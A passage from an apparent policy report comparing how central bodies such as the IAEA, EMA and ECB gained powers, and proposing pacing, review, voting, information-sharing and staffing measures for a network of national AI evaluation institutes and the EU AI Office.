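The table shows when each central body first gained a task or power after it started. For finance and telecoms, the start date is that of the committee or group that preceded the present body.

| Central body | Start | First expansion | Years between | Trigger | Who consented | What governments refused or kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement bureau (BIPM) | 1875 | 1921: electrical units and physical constants | 46 | Science and industry needed common electrical units | Member states, by amending the treaty | Control of their own institutes |
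| IAEA | 1957 | 1970: safeguards on all peaceful nuclear material in NPT members without nuclear weapons | 13 | Fear that more countries would build the bomb | Each state that joined the treaty | The nuclear powers' exemption; limits on inspectors' access |
| EMA | 1995 | 2000: assessing which products qualify as medicines for rare diseases | 5 | Companies had little reason to develop them | European Parliament and Council | Final approval, which stayed with the Commission; national approval of many medicines |
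| Securities committee, later ESMA | 2001 | 2011: an agency, soon with direct supervision of rating agencies | 10 | The financial crisis | Parliament and Council | Supervision of most firms |
| Telecoms group, later BEREC | 2002 | 2009: a formal role in reviewing national decisions | 7 | Inconsistent national decisions | Parliament and Council | A European authority, and later a full agency |
| Banking committee, later the EBA | 2004 | 2011: drafting rules, settling some disputes and running stress tests | 7 | The financial crisis | Parliament and Council | Daily supervision, until the ECB took over the largest banks in 2014 |
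| AI Office | 2024 | 2026: exclusive supervision of two groups of AI systems | 2 | Overlapping supervision and too few national specialists | Parliament and Council | Certain systems for police, borders, finance and courts, among others |
| AI institutes' network | 2024 | 2025: a coordinator to lead the drafting of guidance | 1 | Members wanted more detailed guidance | The members | Any role in access to models |

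Governments or legislators agreed to every expansion in the table, which fits Pollack's account. They also withheld some authority each time, often in areas Hoffmann would have expected, such as nuclear weapons and policing. The best example of growth led by officials came after the IAEA's first expansion, when its secretariat began planning inspections around whole countries. Governments did not seriously challenge this for about two decades, and the secretariat kept its method when they did.

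Spillover best explains the AI Office's gain, since the Commission argued that a team that had evaluated a model would also understand the chatbot built on it. But the Commission stood to benefit from this argument, because the Office is part of the Commission. Telecoms is the weakest case for spillover, since the Commission made a similar argument about cross-border business for almost twenty years and the national regulators still make the decisions.

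### What separates the centres that grew

The bodies inside the EU expanded sooner than the measurement bureau and the IAEA, and the law probably explains much of the difference. The Commission can propose a wider remit, and if the Parliament and a sufficient majority of governments agree, the change usually binds every member state. The IAEA's Additional Protocol binds only the countries that accept it, and dozens of countries still have no such protocol in force. Five of the table's eight rows come from the EU, so the table makes rapid expansion look more normal than it would be for a global AI body.

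But EU law cannot explain why the telecoms body gained so much less authority than the EMA or the ECB. National medicines agencies had reason to accept a stronger EMA because they kept much of their work and the fees for it, and euro-area governments had reason to accept a stronger ECB because they were about to share the cost of failing banks. Telecoms regulators had neither reason to accept a stronger central body.

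Crises often produced the larger gains in central bodies' authority. Iraq's secret weapons programme led to the IAEA's Additional Protocol, Covid-19 widened the EMA's remit, and the euro crisis brought banks under ECB supervision. Governments also gave the IMO responsibility for marine pollution after the tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground in 1967. But crises can weaken the centre, as when the attacks on Iran led to the IAEA losing access it already had.

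The central bodies' funding also differs. The EMA and the ECB charge the companies they oversee, while the measurement bureau and the IAEA depend mainly on governments that limit their contributions. Companies pay the EMA because they need its assessment to sell their medicines. Its fees therefore depend on a power that legislators granted first, so this difference in funding does not show that fees cause growth.

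Like most research on the subject, these cases are biased because they all come from fields whose central bodies lasted. Debre and Dijkstra (2022), in *Are international organisations in decline?*, note that scholars had studied how organisations begin, develop and die, but had not systematically examined whether they were in decline. A centre that slowly loses staff or influence is easy to overlook, especially if its treaty never changes.

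A central body may also grow because its members want it to. European governments gave the EMA more medicines to assess because they preferred one assessment to many. To show that a centre had escaped its members' control, a critic would need evidence that it had grown in a way they did not intend and could not easily reverse. The IAEA's new method is the closest example, but the secretariat acted within existing agreements, and governments eventually accepted most of the method.

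### What the AI cases can show so far

The AI Office's expansion shows that a central body can gain exclusive powers within two years and without a disaster to prompt it. The timing helped, because the same law postponed rules that companies and governments were not ready to apply. But a single case does not establish a trend, or show how the Office will use its powers. The network's history does not show a clear trend either. The network gained a coordinator but stopped mentioning incident monitoring, and it has no staff or budget of its own to measure.

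A real test of whether central bodies expand might take many years. Mean delegation among the 51 long-lived organisations barely changed between 1975 and 1992, so a two-year study in that period would have shown almost nothing about the rise that followed. AI institutions may change faster because the technology does, but even the incidents of 2026 have not yet produced a new global body.

The next evidence may come from the EU, where the Commission must evaluate the AI Office's powers by August 2028 and may then ask for more. A request would be weak evidence of growth, since the Commission has been asking for more power over telecoms since 2007. The response from member governments and the Parliament would be much better evidence.

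## Pacing and governance measures that keep a network working

Governments can decide how a central AI body receives each power, how often its methods change and who checks its work, even though they can't know how much power it will ask for in ten years. Older networks have tried most of the available measures. Each measure prevents a particular failure but also has drawbacks.

### Moving powers in stages

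If a power moves to the centre before it has the staff to use it, national authorities may stop the work before the centre can take over. A staged start reduces this risk by moving powers one at a time, beginning with those the centre can use soonest. EU legislators designed the AI Act this way, but had to postpone the high-risk rules when preparations fell behind. Even when stages run on time, companies' supervisors keep changing for years, and opponents can ask for a delay before each stage begins.

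A law can also make a transfer depend on what the centre can do. Before taking over chemistry tests, for example, an AI centre might have to employ 15 qualified evaluators and reproduce a national institute's results on an open-weight model. Without such a condition, the work could move on a statutory date to a centre that has no staff to do it. The ECB did something similar when it examined 130 banks before it began supervising them, although that exercise tested the banks more than the ECB. However, whoever certifies the centre as ready can delay the transfer indefinitely. A final date helps if governments must then vote to complete the transfer or drop it.

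### Review clauses, sunset clauses and powers that lapse

A review clause requires governments to re-examine an arrangement by a set date. Without one, an outdated rule can stay in force because nobody has a reason to reopen it. Under a sunset clause, a power lapses on a set date unless legislators renew it.

Reviews don't always restrain the centre. The 1993 law on EU medicines required a review within six years, and legislators then sent more medicines through the central procedure. Regular reviews also take up staff time and give the central body repeated opportunities to ask for more authority.

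The AI Act, as the European Parliament and Council amended it in 2026, has a provision that falls between the two clauses. It gives the Commission the power, for five years at a time, to change certain details of the Act by itself, including the computing threshold for the most strictly regulated class of models. The Commission must report on these powers nine months before each period ends, which for the original powers means by about November 2028. The powers then renew automatically for another five years unless the Parliament or the Council objects at least three months before the period ends. Either institution can also revoke them at any time.

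A true sunset clause suits exceptional powers, such as the power to stop a release, better than powers that evaluators use every week. If the power to demand access to unreleased models expired during an election campaign, institutes could lose access for reasons unrelated to their work.

Emergency powers need the shortest time limits, because a measure that governments accept in a crisis may otherwise become permanent without a proper debate. ESMA's restrictions on short selling lapse within three months unless it renews them. In March 2020 it lowered the threshold for reporting short positions, then renewed the measure three times and let it expire after a year. The limit therefore worked, although the EU made the lower threshold permanent in 2022 through its ordinary procedure. An AI centre could have a similar power to hold back Heron for 30 days, and would need a vote of the members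 to extend the order. However, an order may expire before the danger has passed, and a developer may wait for it to end.

### Legal clocks and model releases

One new model every three months is a reasonable and probably cautious estimate for a single leading developer. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Opus 4.1 in August and Opus 4.5 in November. OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, GPT-5.1 in November and GPT-5.2 in December. Going by the announced dates, the gaps between each company's successive releases ranged from 29 to 111 days and averaged 78. In 2026 Anthropic had Mythos 5 in use by June and Mythos 5.1 by September.

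| Clock | Length | New models from one developer in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Testing time that the EU's code of practice treats as appropriate for most evaluations | At least 20 working days | 0.3 |
| Time for the Parliament and Council to object when the Commission changes details of the AI Act | 3 months, extendable to 6 | 1 to 2 |
| AI Office's reply to a national request | Up to 4 months | 1.3 |
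| EMA's standard assessment, without clock-stops | Up to 210 days | 2.3 |
| From the AI Office's first enforcement powers to the deadline for reviewing them | 2 years | 8 |
| Commission's powers to change details of the AI Act | 5 years, renewable | 20 |

An essay in The Regulatory Review criticises the AI Act for relying on yearly reviews and on Commission amendments that are slow in practice. On this estimate, a year spans about four models. Slow updates do more harm to tests than to rules about who holds a power, because a test that stays the same for five years would be useless, while a five-year limit on who holds a power may be sensible.

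### Keeping tests and answers up to date

Without a guaranteed evaluation period, the developer decides how thorough a test can be. The EU's code provides at least 20 working days for most evaluations of the most serious risks, according to Charnock and colleagues. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) describes a July 2026 proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that developers submit their models to a US standards body up to 30 days before release, first voluntarily and later as a condition of sale. The maximum period in his proposal is almost the same length as the EU's minimum.

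The window should open only when the evaluators have a working model and the documents they need, and it should pause while the developer answers questions, as the EMA's clock does. Otherwise a slow developer could use up the evaluators' time. The delay is a considerable drawback, since 30 days is about a third of the time a model remains its developer's newest. Rolling review, which the EMA used for Covid-19 vaccines, would shorten the wait.

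Old tests can also stop being useful. The *Best Practice* guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns against "saturated" tests, on which the best models all score too highly for the results to distinguish them. A network can prevent this by giving every method a date on which members must revise, confirm or withdraw it. Metrologists do much the same with the provisional value for the kilogram. Nguyen and colleagues want a US body's charter to require regular revision, and want the body to describe its early findings as provisional. Revision makes it harder to compare old scores with new ones, so evaluators would have to run both versions of a test on at least one model.

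Deadlines for answering national requests stop the centre from ignoring a complaint that no one else may act on. The AI Office has four months to reply, but a network could require a first answer within two weeks and let the national authority take temporary measures if none came. But a centre that has to answer every weak complaint quickly will have less time for serious ones.

### Central goals and local discretion

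National institutes may notice before the centre does that a test has stopped working. In *Learning from Difference*, Sabel and Zeitlin (2007) use the term "experimentalist governance" for an approach in which rules change in response to such experience. The centre and the members first agree on broad goals and on how to measure progress. Each member then pursues the goals in its own way, but must report its results and let its peers compare them with everyone else's. Finally, the members revise the goals, measures and procedures, and start again.

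Members of an AI network might agree to test how much a model helps novices make chemical weapons. One member's institute could run a trial with students while another's used automated questions. If the trial showed a danger that the questions had missed, the second member would have to explain the difference or change its method. Measurement institutes work similarly, except that everyone in a key comparison measures the same thing.

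Sabel and Zeitlin (2012) argue that the approach suits international fields particularly well, because no sovereign can set the goals, and conditions vary too much for uniform rules. But it often needs outside pressure, which in the EU usually comes from a court or the Commission. Either can threaten reluctant members with an outcome they would like less than cooperation.

Some political scientists doubt how much the theory of experimentalist governance adds. Börzel (2012), in *Experimentalist governance in the EU: The emperor's new clothes?*, asks whether it differs from existing ideas about governance. Fossum finds the theory useful for thinking about diverse political systems, but examines its assumptions about individual behaviour and its relation to hierarchy. Verdun (2012), in *Experimentalist governance in the European Union*, sees its value in cases where the EU lacks clear authority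 and governments reject a single policy. Sabel and Zeitlin's examples support some of these doubts. They include medicines, telecoms and financial services, whose central bodies have very different powers, so the theory explains more about how rules change than about who should hold authority.

Burkhard Eberlein raised another objection in 2010, after studying EU electricity regulation. He expected experimentalist governance to matter less over time, because once members know what works, they can write it into law and enforce it, and they start to argue about who wins and who loses. Rangoni and Zeitlin (2021), in *Is experimentalist governance self-limiting or self-reinforcing?*, followed the same field for longer and concluded that the approach had reinforced itself, as regulators kept returning to comparison and revision when new problems arose. Their evidence comes from one industry, and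 Zeitlin helped to invent the theory.

Zeitlin and Rangoni (2022) compared electricity and banking in *EU Regulation Between Uniformity, Differentiation, and Experimentalism*. They found that governments can accept uniform rules if national officials help to revise them regularly based on experience. AI institutes could therefore all use one method at a time, as long as they replaced it often.

AI meets one of the theory's main conditions, since nobody yet knows the best way to test a frontier model. But the approach works best when no single member can impose its will, and AI fits that condition badly because the US government can withhold the models that everyone else wants to compare. The institutes' network also has no court or Commission to press a reluctant member to cooperate.

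### Votes, lead evaluators and appeals

Unanimity lets a government block a bad finding about its own company. Majority voting, which the EMA's main committee uses when it can't reach consensus, prevents this. In a network of ten, a simple majority would need six votes and a two-thirds majority seven, so four countries could block a finding under the two-thirds rule. A lower threshold makes it easier to outvote a government, which may then ignore the finding or leave the network. Excluding a developer's home country from votes on its models would be fairer, but the United States would probably refuse.

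An institute that always leads the testing may grow close to developers, and the other institutes can end up copying its habits. Rotating the lead prevents this. The ECB moves the coordinators of its joint teams every few years, but it loses people who know a bank well. A strict rota would also sometimes give Heron to an institute without chemists. The EMA instead chooses leads for their competence, but a few strong agencies then do much of the work. AI networks could choose the lead for competence and reserve places on the team for institutes that are still learning.

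Appointing a second evaluator, as the EMA does for each new medicine, guards against a mistake by the first. It nearly doubles the testing cost and adds little protection if both institutes use the same methods.

Even two evaluators can be wrong, so a network needs an appeals process. The EMA's re-examination can last 60 active days, about two-thirds of the three months before an AI developer's next model, so an AI appeal would need a much shorter limit. Appeals should also be open to others, such as two dissenting institutes, because no developer will appeal against a finding that is too lenient. Appeals would cause delays, especially if well-funded developers challenged every finding.

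The centre's own work needs checking too. The measurement bureau took part in the latest kilogram comparison alongside nine other institutes, so the comparison could have exposed its errors as well as theirs. An AI centre could likewise mark a sample of answers that national institutes had already marked, and outside auditors could examine its accounts and conflicts of interest. The Commission, by contrast, will evaluate its own AI Office in 2028. An outside audit costs money and gives more people access to sensitive findings.

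### Money and departures

A network that depends on one kind of funder is vulnerable to that funder. Governments have frozen the IAEA's regular budget, and the EMA earns annual fees only from medicines that stay on the market. Nguyen and colleagues compare developers that pay their own evaluators with the issuers who paid credit rating agencies before the 2008 crisis. They would use industry money for shared testing tools but not for setting standards, and would have public-interest institutions carry out the evaluations. They would also write funding and model access into the same multi-year agreements, so that a developer could not quietly withdraw either. Separate budgets are less flexible, however, because a surplus for testing tools could not cover a shortfall for standards.

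A network can cope with a member's departure more easily if it has notice. Before Brexit, the EMA gave the evaluators taking over Britain's medicines almost a year to prepare. An AI network could require members to give a year's notice before leaving, train a deputy for every lead evaluator and keep copies of each test at two institutes. The extra copies would spread hazardous material more widely, and none of these measures would replace a departing country's influence over its developers.

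### Three levels of access to information

Networks also fail when members share too little to work together, or so much that developers stop trusting them. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share with an International Network of AISIs?* (Thurnherr, 2025) proposes a way for the UK and US institutes, which are closest to leading developers, to decide what to share. They would ask whether a leak could help someone build more capable models or threaten national security, and whether the information belongs to a company. If both answers are no, they would share it. If either is yes, they would not share it with the whole network, and if they are unsure, they would decide case by case. A network could easily turn these categories into access levels.

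| Level | Who receives the information | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All members, by default | Lessons on running an institute; standards for evaluation and risk management; testing software; definitions of AI incidents |
| 2 | Members, case by case | Early research; risk estimates and forecasts; detailed test methods; test results once a model is on the market |
| 3 | No one by default, though perhaps trusted allies bilaterally | Test results before release; access to unreleased models; reports of cyber incidents at developers; model weights and other trade secrets |

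The levels protect developers, but they prevent most members from seeing the findings that would matter most before a release. C would learn what A's institute had found about Heron only after Heron went on sale, if at all. Nguyen and colleagues suggest a partial solution for a US body, which would publish unclassified ratings, give the developer detailed findings in confidence and keep the most dangerous details classified. A network could do the same by opening level 3 to the two institutes testing a model and sending every member a short rating before release. Even a rating carries some risk. Thurnherr warns that leaked results could point attackers towards methods they had not thought promising.

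Sharing less can occasionally help. Thurnherr notes that if institutes avoid all duplication, they may end up with the same blind spots, and that a strategy is harder to correct once several institutes have adopted it. Thurnherr also expected the proposal to need frequent changes, because Britain and the United States might lose their special position. In September 2026, the US government temporarily treated Britain as one of the countries that should wait.

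### How many evaluators a network needs

Suppose a network has ten members, developers release 24 important models a year and one evaluation takes 60 person-days. These figures are invented and leave out the cost of computing. If every member tests every model, the work takes 14,400 person-days a year (10 × 24 × 60). If two institutes test each model and the other eight each spend five days reviewing the results, it takes 3,840 (24 × (2 × 60 + 8 × 5)). A centre working alone needs only 1,440 (24 × 60), but no other institute checks its work.

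An evaluator who works 220 days a year has about 18 working days in an average 30-day window, so the yearly totals understate how many people the network needs when three releases coincide.

| Arrangement | Person-days a year | Staff if work is spread evenly | Staff for three releases in one 30-day window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every member tests every model | 14,400 | 65 | 100 |
| Two evaluators and eight reviews | 3,840 | 17 | 27 |
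| Centre alone | 1,440 | 7 | 10 |

The figure of 27 is still too low, because the other institutes can't review a finding before the evaluators have drafted it. If the reviews take the last five working days, each testing institute has 13 days to do 60 person-days of work, so it needs five evaluators. That makes 30 people across the six institutes testing the three models. The other four institutes each need three people to review all three models in five days, which adds 12. The testing institutes can use their own evaluators for their reviews, so the network needs 42 people in total, compared with 17 based on the yearly average.

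If there were 24 releases a year and developers chose their dates independently, three or more windows would open in nearly a third of 30-day periods. Developers often respond to one another's launches, so the real figure could be higher.

The network could keep 42 evaluators and give them research to do in quiet months. It could also start testing before the final version of a model was ready, borrow staff from universities, or test the most dangerous models fully and the others less thoroughly. Tests that use less computing might help, but the network's members regard it as an open question whether they are good practice. Letting the centre work alone seems to require the fewest staff, but it saves about 11 a year only by giving up the second evaluator and the reviews.

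### Signs that a network is failing

Repeated tests can be an early sign of trouble. A network that has agreed on two evaluators per model should find out why a third and fourth institute are running much the same test. They may have spotted a weakness in the first result, which is healthy. If the duplication continues, they probably don't trust the lead evaluators or can't get their results.

Late findings are easy to measure because every model has a release date. The network could publish the share of its findings that reached members before release. A fall from 80% to 50% would mean that its testing windows were too short or its staff too few, even if its reports were improving. The overall share can hide delays on the most important models if the network is on time with minor updates.

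Withheld models are harder to count, because an institute may not know that a model exists. The network could list major releases and record which institutes had access to each one beforehand, and for how long. A single refusal may have an innocent explanation, such as a security problem at the developer, but several refusals to the same institute suggest that its access depends on another government's approval.

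Members may stop sending staff long before they leave the network. A government that has lost interest can keep its seat and its vote while it leaves posts empty, volunteers for no evaluations and sends an official who cannot discuss the tests. A small country may have few experts to send, so a small contribution is not in itself a warning. A sharp fall in contributions is more worrying, especially at an institute that used to lead.
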